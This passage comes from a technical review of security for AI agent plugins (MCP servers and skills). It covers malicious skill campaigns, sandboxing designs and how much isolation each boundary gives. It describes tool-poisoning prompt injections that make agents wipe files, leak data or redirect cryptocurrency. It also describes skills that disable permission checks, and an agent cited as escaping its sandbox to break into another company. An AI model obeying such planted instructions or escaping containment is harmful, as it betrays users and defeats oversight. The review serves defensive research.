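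A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. The actor presented each one as a connector for a different well-known brand and included the same 26 lines of text in all of them, including assurances that they never transmitted the user's credentials. There were therefore far fewer than 157 independent attackers, and the statistics on techniques partly reflect one actor's template.

On the other hand, 157 is probably an undercount. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspects they had not confirmed. About 2% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the same share held for all the unconfirmed suspects, the tests missed roughly 80 malicious skills. Another 93% contained code that the tests had not triggered within the 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues do not say how much of this dormant code was harmful, so the true number could be far higher. The tests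 also left out skills that matched none of the 14 patterns.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, chat accounts and calendars, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the security company Koi reports that it examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It traced 335 of these to what appeared to be one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (2026) reported the malicious skills in the trade press on 3 February.

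The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters. Their documentation listed a helper program as a requirement and explained where to get it. The helper was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. The skill itself could be little more than text, and the Windows download came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners could not open. The helper ran with the user's rights whether the user or the agent followed the instructions.

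One of the six skills outside the campaign was a weather tool. It read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials, and sent the contents to an outside address.

Guo and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. In 607 of them (86.3%), the attack relied on a fake prerequisite. Two accounts published 81% of the collection. The researchers started with skills named in public reports and then looked for others by the same authors, which favours known campaigns. The collection therefore doesn't measure what share of all skills is malicious, and fake prerequisites may be less common among unreported attacks.

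Twelve of the 703 skills attacked the agent's own settings or goals, a kind of attack with no close equivalent in ordinary malicious software. One added an entry to Claude Code's settings so that every new session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

After the reports of early 2026, ClawHub began to screen skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners, and with a tool called ClawScan. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. Another contained 22 MB of padding, which put its file over the size limit of many scanners.

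Guo and colleagues measured how well such screening works. VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703 skills from ClawHub, but only 22% of a broader set of 3,944, most of which the researchers had generated to cover many kinds of attack. The most sensitive detector designed for skills caught 98% of the broader set, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the popular skills that the researchers considered harmless (937 of 4,000), more than a marketplace could reasonably block. Screening is useful against campaigns that somebody has already described, but given these results, passing a scan is little reason to run a new skill with full rights.

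### Why the rates run from 0.16% to 12%

Two other studies of ClawHub reported rates between those of Liu and Koi. *ClawdPwned* classified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious, and the security company Snyk, whose figures Guo and colleagues cite, confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two directories | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
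| *ClawdPwned*, ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Snyk, ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |

Most of the gap between the highest and lowest rates comes from mass uploads. ClawHub was small when ClawHavoc began, so the campaign's 335 skills made up almost 12% of it. Without them, Koi's first count would be six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the largest actor in the study by Liu and colleagues, their rate falls to 0.07%. The two rates then differ by a factor of about three instead of about 75.

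The share of skills found to be malicious also depends on when they were counted. By 16 February Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled, but ClawHub had grown almost fourfold, so the share fell. Unit 42 cites an even higher estimate of about 17%, which the security company Bitdefender reported for OpenClaw's first few weeks.

The studies also used different standards of evidence. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved during a test and two reviewers agreed that this was deliberate. Koi could recognise most of its cases by their nearly identical tactics. Different dates and criteria may also explain why *ClawdPwned* and Snyk found so much less than Koi on the same marketplace, though their published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Some widely quoted rates measure something else. For example, the figure of over 26% for skills with security problems includes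 problems caused by careless programming.

All these rates are based on the skills on offer, not on installations. A user's risk may be much lower than these rates if they install a few popular skills from established developers, or higher if they search for free cryptocurrency tools.

### Poisoned descriptions and later changes

A plugin can do harm even if its code is harmless. In tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction to the model in a tool's description. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together, so an instruction in one can change how it uses another. Bühler and colleagues call this a puppet attack. In their example, the description of a server that tells the time contains an instruction to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer the model makes with a separate wallet tool.

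A plugin that passes a check before installation can still change later, which is known as a rug pull. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that behaves normally until after the third call, when its description changes to include an instruction to read a system configuration file and retrieve keys.

A publisher may be able to change what a plugin does without changing its files. Unit 42 found a financial-advice skill that began every session by downloading a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The skill directed the agent to recommend these products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and the installed files would stay as the user first saw them.

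It is unclear how common tool poisoning is among MCP servers. Bühler and colleagues cite a study in which a scanner reported it in 5% of 73 servers, or about four. The sample is small, and a scanner's match does not prove that the server's author meant harm.

### AgentBound: separate permissions for each server

AgentBound is a research system that gives each MCP server only the access it needs, without changing the server's code. Bühler and colleagues modeled it on Android, where an app must declare that it uses things such as the camera or the phone's location.

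Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs. The developer chooses these from a fixed list that includes reading files, writing files, reading environment variables, running commands and connecting to the network. A server can't receive any kind of access that its manifest doesn't list.

The entries in a manifest are general, so the agent has to make them specific before the server starts. Permission to read files becomes permission to read a particular folder, and network access becomes access to a particular web address. The user approves these choices in a dialog. Developers can list fixed destinations in advance, such as an online service the server always contacts, but the user has to approve folders again whenever they change.

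AgentBound then uses the software Docker to start each server in its own container. A container is a group of processes that can access only its own files and network connections. It shares the computer's kernel, so it is less isolated than a virtual machine. The container starts with no access to the user's data. AgentBound adds the approved folders and environment variables and sets a firewall to block all network traffic except what was approved. The server cannot open the rest of the home directory because those files don't exist inside the container.

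This design has two gaps. The user approves a web address, but the firewall checks only its IP address, so the server could also reach any other site hosted at that IP address. The container also downloads and installs the server's package before the network limits take effect. Docker attaches shared folders when it creates a container, so malicious installation code could presumably read those folders and send their contents anywhere. Computers that leave the IOMMU off during startup have a similar period without protection. Bühler and colleagues did not report testing either gap.

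The current version controls access to files, environment variables and the network, the resources most servers use. Finer control over the clipboard, camera or location would need a separate trusted program on the user's computer.

### Who writes the manifests

Almost no existing server has a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a tool to write them. They chose the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars in a public directory and were able to download 296. For each one, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which GPT-5 merged into one.

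The researchers sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers. About 74% of the developers did not respond, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The researchers reported that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure counts only the 21 developers who reached a verdict. One developer objected that the manifest included permission to read files, although the server only contacted online services.

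A more detailed check gives the tool stronger support. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The automatic manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, about 96%, and matched completely for 28 servers. The 96% somewhat overstates the tool's accuracy, since most servers plainly don't need most permissions. But 23 of the 29 disagreements were permissions that the tool had left out, which could stop part of a server from working but would not expose the user's data. The other six were permissions that the tool had included unnecessarily.

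### A file tool and a web tool under a poisoned description

The main example in the AgentBound study is an agent that writes documentation for a software project, using one MCP server for files and another for web pages. The user lets the file server read the project folder but write only to the README, where the documentation will go. The web page server may contact only the documentation website for the software that the project uses.

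Suppose an attacker then adds a poisoned description to an update. The description tells the model to overwrite each file with empty content right after reading it, and to send the original contents to the attacker's website if a web tool is available. The model follows these instructions and requests both actions. The table shows the outcome of these requests and of two variations that follow from the same permissions.

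| Request | Relevant permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | File server may read the project folder | Allowed, because the task needs it |
| Overwrite the source file with nothing | File server may only read the project folder | Blocked |
| Send the contents to the attacker's website | Web server may contact only the documentation site | Blocked |
| Overwrite the README with nothing | File server may write to the README | Allowed |
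| Send the contents to the documentation site | Web server may contact the documentation site | Allowed |

Separate containers help against malicious code in the file server, which has no network access and so cannot send a file anywhere directly. The containers do not stop the model from passing data between servers. Once the file server returns a source file, the file's text is in the model's context, and the model can include it in a request to the web server. Only the limit on where the web server can connect then prevents the leak.

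The protection also depends on how narrowly the user sets the permissions. The file server's manifest lists both reading and writing because the server needs both. The source files survive only because the user made the project folder read-only. Even with AgentBound working as designed, a user who found the dialogs tedious and gave the server write access to the whole folder would lose the files.

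### What AgentBound stopped and what it missed

Bühler and colleagues first wrote their own malicious server, which tried to steal a private SSH key, a file that lets its owner log in to other computers. Without a sandbox, the server stole the key. It could still read the key but not send it when network access was blocked, and it could not read the key when file access was blocked as well.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, including the false Google Maps server and a rug pull. A ninth combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped the parts that targeted files or other system resources. It did not stop the remaining five:

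- The clock server that redirected cryptocurrency transfers, because the wallet tool was allowed to make transfers and only the recipient changed.
- A WeChat server with a flaw that let attackers insert their own database commands, because the server needed the database for its work.
- Two servers that inserted instructions into the model's context without touching files or the network.
- A server with a programming flaw that did not involve system resources.

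In all five cases, the harmful action was permitted or needed no permission. Narrower permissions would not have helped much. The agent would have needed a way to judge whether the user wanted a permitted action, or to track where the data and instructions behind it came from.

The tests were also easier for AgentBound than a real attack would be, because the researchers or their tool had written the manifests. A malicious developer could request far more access than the server needs, and the user would have to notice that, for instance, a weather tool requests access to read the home directory. The tests included no attempts to break out of the container. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in Docker could let an attacker bypass AgentBound, and they include Docker, parts of the Linux kernel and the software that runs JavaScript and Python packages in its trusted computing base.

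The sandbox added little delay. Once a server was running, each operation took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, but users would hardly notice because a server usually starts once per session and each reply from the model takes much longer. These figures exclude the time to download and install packages.

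Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound for MCP servers, so it would not have stopped most of the malicious skills found on ClawHub, which do not run as servers. If a user or an agent installs a fake prerequisite outside any container, the permissions set for other plugins do not restrict it.

### Permissions for each call

A permission that covers a whole server applies equally to every call to it, which can be too crude. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new project, then publish the project on GitHub. This is fine if the file contains only harmless settings, but if it contains a private key, the same two steps make the key public. The researchers, from Brown University, saw Claude 4.5 Haiku publish a key this way.

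The prototype sets separate limits for each call. Before anyone uses a tool, a program analyses its source code and lists everything it might do to files or the network. The list would show, for example, that a file-writing tool also sends usage statistics to its developer. The developer then adds a small sandbox around each of these actions, and the analysis confirms that none has been missed. When the model requests a call, software on the user's side compares the list with the user's policy. It either refuses the call or forwards it with rules for that call only, such as allowing writes only in the current project folder.

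Adam and colleagues tested this on an existing server for software developers. They devised three scenarios, each with one version the user would want to succeed and one a good defence would block. They replayed the same recorded sessions under four forms of protection.

| Protection | Wanted actions allowed | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
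| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each action | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Anthropic had developed the fixed sandbox. It blocked a change the user had requested to a command-line settings file, because such changes are usually suspicious. It also let out the private key and the hidden usage statistics, because its rules allowed network access.

The evidence is preliminary because there were only six test cases, all chosen by the system's designers. The tests also assumed that a correct policy was available for every call, and writing such policies may be the hardest part. Unlike AgentBound, the Brown system requires developers to change their tools, and its prototype can analyse only tools written in Rust. Bühler and colleagues cite a figure that 93% of MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python, and Adam and colleagues expect reliable analysis to be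 considerably harder in those languages.

### Limits enforced by the Linux kernel

Linux can also restrict a single process without a container. *Sandlock* (2026) combines the kernel features Landlock, which limits the files a process can reach, and seccomp, which filters its system calls. Neither requires administrator rights. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the process is doing at the time. Sandlock can apply rules to individual web requests, so it could in principle distinguish between sites that share an IP address, which AgentBound's firewall cannot do. It can also give a process a temporary copy of a folder, so that changes do not affect the originals.

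Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds when a process starts, far less than AgentBound's containers add, though the measurements come from different machines and programs. With so short a delay, an agent could start a new sandbox for every command, including each script in a skill.

*Governed MCP* (2026) instead proposes a checkpoint in the kernel for tool calls. The Model Context Protocol leaves safety checks to the agent, so an attacker who controls the agent's process can skip them. A checkpoint in the kernel would be much harder to avoid, but it would cover only the calls. Catching a tool that does something extra once it is running, like the false Google Maps server, also requires limits on the tool's own process.

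### What agent products do by default

In the first half of 2026, the usual protection was to ask the user for permission, sometimes with one sandbox around a whole tool server. Researchers had not found that separate permissions for each plugin were standard practice, although individual products may have become stricter since.

Adam and colleagues describe permission requests as common in agent applications. People get tired of these requests and approve them without much thought, and many can't tell what a command will do. An approved script can normally do everything the user's account allows. Adam and colleagues also describe fixed sandboxes like Anthropic's as similar to the baseline protection providers use today.

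Liu and colleagues found that installing a skill typically gave it the user's full rights, with little checking or confirmation. Some malicious skills also tried to prevent permission requests. Three used a Claude Code option that turns off its permission checks, and another forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions.

OpenClaw relies heavily on marketplace screening. Unit 42 reports that skills run inside the agent's process, with no isolation from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can therefore use any account the agent is logged in to. In June 2026, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. This may catch more malicious skills before installation, but it does not limit what a skill can do once installed.

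## Software sandboxes compared with isolation enforced by hardware

The limits on a plugin are only as strong as the code and hardware that enforce them. Nearly all sandboxes use both software and hardware, although people often classify them as one or the other. The MMU, which is hardware, stops one container's processes from reading another's memory, and the IOMMU follows page tables that software writes. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes how this works with VFIO, a Linux framework that lets an ordinary program operate a device directly. The program specifies a region of its own memory, and the kernel finds the physical pages behind it and sets up the IOMMU so that the device can reach them.

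It is more useful to compare sandboxes by how much code stands between the plugin and the host, the computer outside the sandbox, because a plugin can attack any code that handles its requests. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in a language runtime, in a kernel shared with the host, or in a virtual machine with its own kernel. A finer ranking, from weakest to strongest, is a language runtime, a process with limits, a container, a user-space kernel, a small virtual machine and a separate computer. This ranking is rough, because a badly configured container can be weaker than a carefully limited process.

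### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, first designed for web browsers. Programmers compile code from languages such as Rust into it, and a program called a runtime turns it into machine code and runs it. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a proposal for financial agents, explains that the code can access only one block of memory. The code cannot make system calls directly. To open a file, it calls a function that the runtime supplies, usually through an interface called WASI, and the runtime checks the request.

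All this happens inside an ordinary process, so the user must trust the runtime and the functions it supplies as well as the kernel. A flaw in the runtime could give a plugin all the rights of that process, which for a local agent are normally the user's. *Type-Checked Compliance* calls the isolation "bulletproof", which is too strong. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) found that some runtimes isolated resources less well in some respects than Docker containers did.

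WebAssembly code also runs somewhat slower. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mathematical function took about 7% longer in WebAssembly than in a small virtual machine on the same computer, and an image-processing function took 47% longer. Compatibility is probably a bigger obstacle for agent plugins, because most MCP servers are ordinary JavaScript or Python programs that developers would have to compile for WebAssembly and might have to change.

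### Process limits and containers

The host's kernel enforces file and system-call limits like Sandlock's, sometimes with help from a supervising program. A plugin that exploits a kernel flaw can escape these limits. *Sandlock* excludes such flaws from its threat model and recommends small virtual machines where potentially hostile users share a computer.

These limits need not slow a plugin much. Sandlock had no measurable effect on the throughput of the database Redis, while Docker reduced it to about 76% of normal. When Sandlock's supervisor had to inspect network messages, their median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still tiny compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

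A container's system calls go to the host's kernel, where one exploitable flaw can expose the host and every other container on it. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, examined seven published container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that giving each container its own kernel would have stopped all seven from reaching the host. They work for Edera, a company that sells this kind of isolation, but the risk of sharing a kernel is widely accepted.

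In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over the 24 months to May 2026. A program in a container can reach only some of the affected code. runc, the software that sets up Docker's containers, had four more flaws, all of which could let code cross the container's boundary to some extent.

Settings can weaken a container further. Docker normally blocks 44 of Linux's more than 300 system calls, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, a sandbox product for agents, started its containers in privileged mode, which turned this filter off. According to Prasakis, the sandboxes built into coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini also rely on a shared kernel or a language runtime.

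### gVisor

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two main parts. The Sentry is an ordinary program that reimplements much of the Linux kernel and handles most of the container's system calls. The Gofer, a separate program, handles access to files. Both communicate with the real kernel when necessary, but the plugin normally doesn't.

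If a plugin makes a malformed system call, gVisor's Sentry handles it instead of the host kernel, so the plugin often can't reach a flaw that exists only in Linux. If the plugin takes over the Sentry, a filter still limits it to 84 kinds of system call, so it would usually need a second flaw to take over the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published gVisor flaws in the same 24 months, none of which allowed a full escape.

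Sandboxes on the same host can still share some data. gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, and *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* studied how information can leak between sandboxes through file data that the host keeps in memory. Such a leak can reveal one sandbox's activity to another even if neither can open the other's files.

The extra kernel slows some work considerably. In Moore and Zenla's web-server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. But *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare system, reports only 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay per new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a reply from the model. Sequential file reads took 20 to 40% longer, which hardly affected those agents. A coding agent that repeatedly compiles a large project would probably be slowed more.

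### Firecracker and other small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own guest kernel, which handles the plugin's system calls. The processor translates memory addresses twice, first using tables that the guest kernel writes and then using tables that the host controls. Even if a plugin takes over the guest kernel, it cannot change the second set of tables to reach the host's memory.

The host still has to run a virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates devices such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate services, simulates very few devices. It has about 85,000 lines of code, and its filter allows 55 kinds of system call. The hosted agent sandboxes from E2B and Vercel also use it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), another agent sandbox, uses Firecracker partly because it starts quickly enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

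Moore and Zenla count the host's entire kernel as trusted, because Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. This describes what the user has to trust better than Prasakis's claim that a plugin in a small virtual machine cannot reach the kernel. However, the plugin has far fewer ways to reach the kernel from a virtual machine than from a container.

A flaw in the monitor can expose the host, and Firecracker had two serious ones in early 2026. One was a memory error in a simulated device, and the other could let an attacker overwrite a file on the host. As of May 2026, nobody had published a complete takeover using either flaw. The fixes were released the same day the flaws were announced, but products don't always adopt new versions promptly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's software for customers' own servers had not changed its default version of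 Firecracker for 399 days.

### How much of the host each product uses

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested five agent sandbox products with their default settings on one server. They ran a short data-analysis script 100 times in each and recorded which system calls reached the host's kernel. They then made 28 checks for information about the host, such as its processor model or the serial number of its disk.

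| Product and underlying software | Boundary | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Host details exposed, out of 28 | Published flaws in the underlying software, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | Small virtual machine | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | Small virtual machine | 13 | 0 | 2 |
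| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | Small virtual machine | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The system-call counts support the usual ranking, but they show only what one script used, and a malicious plugin would look for calls that normal programs don't make. gVisor did best on a different test, which used 14 kernel features that attackers have often exploited. Code in gVisor could reach five of them, and code in Firecracker could reach seven. Firecracker's result is less serious than it looks because a program in a virtual machine reaches these features in the guest kernel first.

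The counts of published flaws are weaker evidence. Few people may have looked for flaws in libkrun, which has no continuous public testing, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its count of zero as unmeasured. The counts also leave out flaws in the Linux kernel, which affect containers most.

### A separate computer

A plugin on a separate computer shares no kernel or memory with the user's machine. It can reach that machine only through the network, so the user must trust their own network software and the program that reads the plugin's messages. A flaw on the plugin's computer exposes that computer and whatever data the user sent there. A hosted sandbox protects the user's laptop in the same way, but the provider usually runs many customers' virtual machines on one server, so the boundary between customers is still a virtual machine.

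Moore and Zenla put the price of renting an entire Amazon server, without virtualisation, at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine. People who want to run Firecracker themselves may also have to pay the higher price, because most rented cloud machines are already virtual machines and cannot run others inside them unless the provider allows it.

Prasakis distinguishes between the boundary that protects the host and the one that controls network traffic. A plugin on a separate computer with an open internet connection can still leak any files the user has copied there. Network controls can also fail. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox and reach the internet, where it broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

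### Start-up times

Published start-up times are hard to compare because researchers begin and end their measurements at different points. The table includes results from *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025), a study of a cloud system designed to start very small sandboxes quickly.

| Boundary | What the researchers timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Creating a sandbox in a specialised system | 0.11 ms | *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* |
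| WebAssembly | Compiling and loading a trivial function | 5.6 ms | Fiasco and colleagues |
| WebAssembly | Compiling and loading an image-processing function | 188 ms | Fiasco and colleagues |
| Process with limits | Time added to one command | About 5 ms | *Sandlock* |
| Docker container | Starting a complete container | 572 ms | Moore and Zenla |
| gVisor | Starting a complete container | 684 ms | Moore and Zenla |
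| Firecracker | Starting a virtual machine for one function | 94 ms | Fiasco and colleagues |
| Firecracker | Starting a virtual machine and a container inside it | 2,422 ms | Moore and Zenla |

The two Firecracker figures differ by a factor of about 26. Fiasco and colleagues used a unikernel, which combines one program with only the parts of an operating system it needs. Moore and Zenla also included the time to start a standard container, which is closer to what a typical plugin would need. WebAssembly was much slower for image processing because the runtime had to compile a large library. The runtime can save the compiled code for later runs, which would avoid most of that delay.

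For many agents, loading packages takes longer than creating the isolation boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container needing three common Python packages, including the machine-learning library PyTorch, took 17.4 seconds to be ready on a computer that had none of the necessary files. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15 of those seconds. A sandbox restored from a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory with one package already loaded, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

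A snapshot helps only if it contains the packages the agent needs. In about 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent asked for new packages after its first step. *SpecBox* (2026) points out that snapshots also don't remove the delay while the client asks an MCP server which tools it offers.

Operators can also start sandboxes in advance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends keeping a pool ready, giving each session a new sandbox and deleting it when the session ends. Reusing a sandbox would be faster, but one user's session could leave behind data or malicious code that affects the next.

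Speed may not be the main reason people go without sandboxes. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox, and complaints included that sandboxes were hard to install. Most respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and a university course, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

### A virtual machine with its own GPU

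The IOMMU becomes part of an agent's sandbox when an operator gives the agent's virtual machine direct control of a GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The host disconnects the GPU from its normal driver and assigns it to VFIO. The virtual machine monitor then uses VFIO to map the virtual machine's memory for the GPU, and the guest runs its own GPU driver.

In a simplified example, a virtual machine has 4 GiB of memory, which the guest numbers as pages 0 to 1,048,575. The host keeps guest page 300 in physical page 2,000,300. When the guest's driver tells the GPU to write to page 300, the IOMMU sends the data to physical page 2,000,300. If a malicious plugin makes the GPU try to access page 1,048,576, the IOMMU finds no entry for it and blocks the request.

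This arrangement should avoid several weaknesses that Thunderclap found in ordinary drivers. Every mapped page belongs entirely to the virtual machine, so no host data shares a page with a GPU buffer. The mappings can stay in place until the virtual machine stops, although the host must then clear the IOTLB before reusing the memory. An attack on the GPU driver, like the one in GPUBreach, should give the attacker control of the guest's kernel instead of the host's.

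The IOMMU doesn't protect the guest from its own GPU, which can reach all of the guest's memory. It also has no control over data or altered firmware that one user leaves on the card, so the operator has to clear or check the card before giving it to someone else.

The operator may have to hand over other devices along with the GPU. Linux puts devices that it cannot reliably isolate from each other into one IOMMU group, and VFIO treats the group as a single unit. The kernel documentation that Debian distributes gives several reasons for grouping devices:

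- A single card may contain several devices with hidden connections between them.
- A bridge may pass requests from one device to another without sending them through the IOMMU, if it lacks a feature called Access Control Services (ACS).
- A bridge to the older PCI bus may make all the devices behind it look like one device.

Suppose a GPU and the host's disk controller sit behind a bridge without ACS, and the operator gives only the GPU to a virtual machine. A malicious guest might then use the GPU to send requests directly to the disk controller. According to Red Hat's *Appendix E. Working with IOMMU Groups*, IOMMU groups are meant to prevent this kind of unintended DMA between devices.

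For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers contained dangerous agents in virtual machines and used passthrough to give some of the machines GPUs, each in its own IOMMU group. The paper describes this setup as weaker than a virtual machine without a GPU and states that cloud providers avoid passthrough for untrusted work. That claim seems too broad, since *MaLV-OS* (2025) calls passthrough the most common way to provide GPUs in public clouds, and NVIDIA documents it for containers in encrypted virtual machines.

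### A GPU shared through the host's driver

Passthrough dedicates a whole GPU to one sandbox, so operators often let several sandboxes share a GPU through the driver in the host's kernel. The plugin then sends complex requests to a large, fully privileged driver on the host. GPUBreach showed that a flaw in such a driver can let a program take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

gVisor does not remove this problem. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, it passes GPU operations on to the host's driver. The original design, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly did not aim to isolate GPU programs any better than the driver and hardware already did. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for its gVisor service, warns that the sandbox does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver. It also advises against letting sandboxes take turns on one GPU,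 because the card does not fully isolate them.

The software that connects containers to GPUs adds more code to trust. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* reports that the security company Wiz found serious flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit for this purpose that could let a malicious container escape. Edera also complains that clusters commonly load GPU drivers into the kernel of every server, even those that never run GPU work. The published flaws are real, though Edera benefits commercially from such concerns.

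*Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) describes SR-IOV, a feature of some GPUs that makes one physical card appear as several virtual devices. The host can assign each device to a different virtual machine, and the IOMMU can use a separate page table for each. The card still has to keep the users' data apart in GPU memory.

### Encrypted virtual machines and attested GPUs

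A confidential virtual machine protects the guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the cloud company's software cannot read it. Before sending secrets, the customer can ask for attestation, which is a record, signed by the hardware, of the firmware and software it has loaded. Some GPUs can also provide attestation. Attestation partly solves the identity problem that Rothwell described, because it can reveal replaced firmware as well as a false product name.

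Encrypted virtual machines offer little protection against malicious agent plugins. A plugin running inside one can still read the secrets the customer put there, and attestation does not show that approved software is free of flaws. These machines help more when a customer wants to run an agent on someone else's server without letting the server's owner see the data.

*C8s* (2026) explains that a GPU in this mode serves only one encrypted virtual machine at a time, unless the hardware can divide the card. Several containers can share the GPU if they run inside the same virtual machine, but then the encryption no longer separates them from each other.

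Measurements of the extra delay vary. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that containers did not inherently start more slowly in encrypted virtual machines than in ordinary ones. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), the existing system for confidential containers had the largest overhead of the technologies compared, and its operations took roughly 0.3 to 2.5 seconds. Much of that overhead may come from the container software and the virtual machine around it.

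### Timing leaks, configuration and cost

Even a correctly configured IOMMU can leak information through timing. Devices under the same IOMMU share its IOTLB, so heavy use by one can push out another's translations and slow its next memory access. In *IOTLB-SC*, Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman (2023) used this effect with a programmable card in a server, which could pick up activity patterns from a GPU running a database and receive hidden messages from another device.

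The card did not read the database's memory, so this is a much smaller leak than a normal DMA attack. An attacker would also need control of a suitable device under the same IOMMU, though some cloud companies rent out programmable cards. The test server had four IOMMUs for each processor, so an operator could reduce the risk by connecting different customers' devices to different IOMMUs. The risk also depends on the hardware design. Costa and colleagues note that some Arm designs spread the cache among groups of devices, while Intel and AMD use a central one.

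As of 2023, Tiemann and colleagues knew of no IOMMU bypass caused by the hardware alone. They traced all earlier bypasses to incorrect settings or flawed software. Configuration is therefore the larger practical concern, and passthrough requires a good deal of it. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that IBM's engineers had to change settings for the IOMMU, ACS and SR-IOV, among others, before their GPU virtual machines worked well.

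After this tuning, most of IBM's AI training jobs lost less than 5% of their speed. *MaLV-OS* reports an average overhead of 13%, with GPU utilisation 27% lower in its virtual machines than on the same computers without virtualisation. Passthrough can also leave an expensive card idle while the agent waits for something else, because no other virtual machine can use it in the meantime.

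## Which lessons from the IOMMU apply to agent plugins, and which do not

People often call MCP the USB-C of AI because one standard connection replaces separate integrations for every model and tool. *MCP Is the USB-C of AI*, an article whose author has also used the comparison, argues that it hides the question of trust. The protocol specifies how a server connects to an agent, but not whether the user should allow the connection.

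The history of USB-C supports this objection. The same socket can carry plain USB or Thunderbolt, and Markettos and colleagues found that when a Thunderbolt device requested access, Windows showed the device's name but did not explain what rights it would get. A malicious USB stick can pose as a keyboard and type commands, so the article understates the risk from USB when it claims that an MCP server can tell a laptop to email files to a stranger but a keyboard can't.

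The IOMMU is a more useful precedent for safer plugins than USB Power Delivery, which the article suggests as a model. In USB Power Delivery, devices negotiate how much power to send before sending it, which works only if both sides are honest. The IOMMU enforces its limits whatever the device reports.

### Seven rules that carry over

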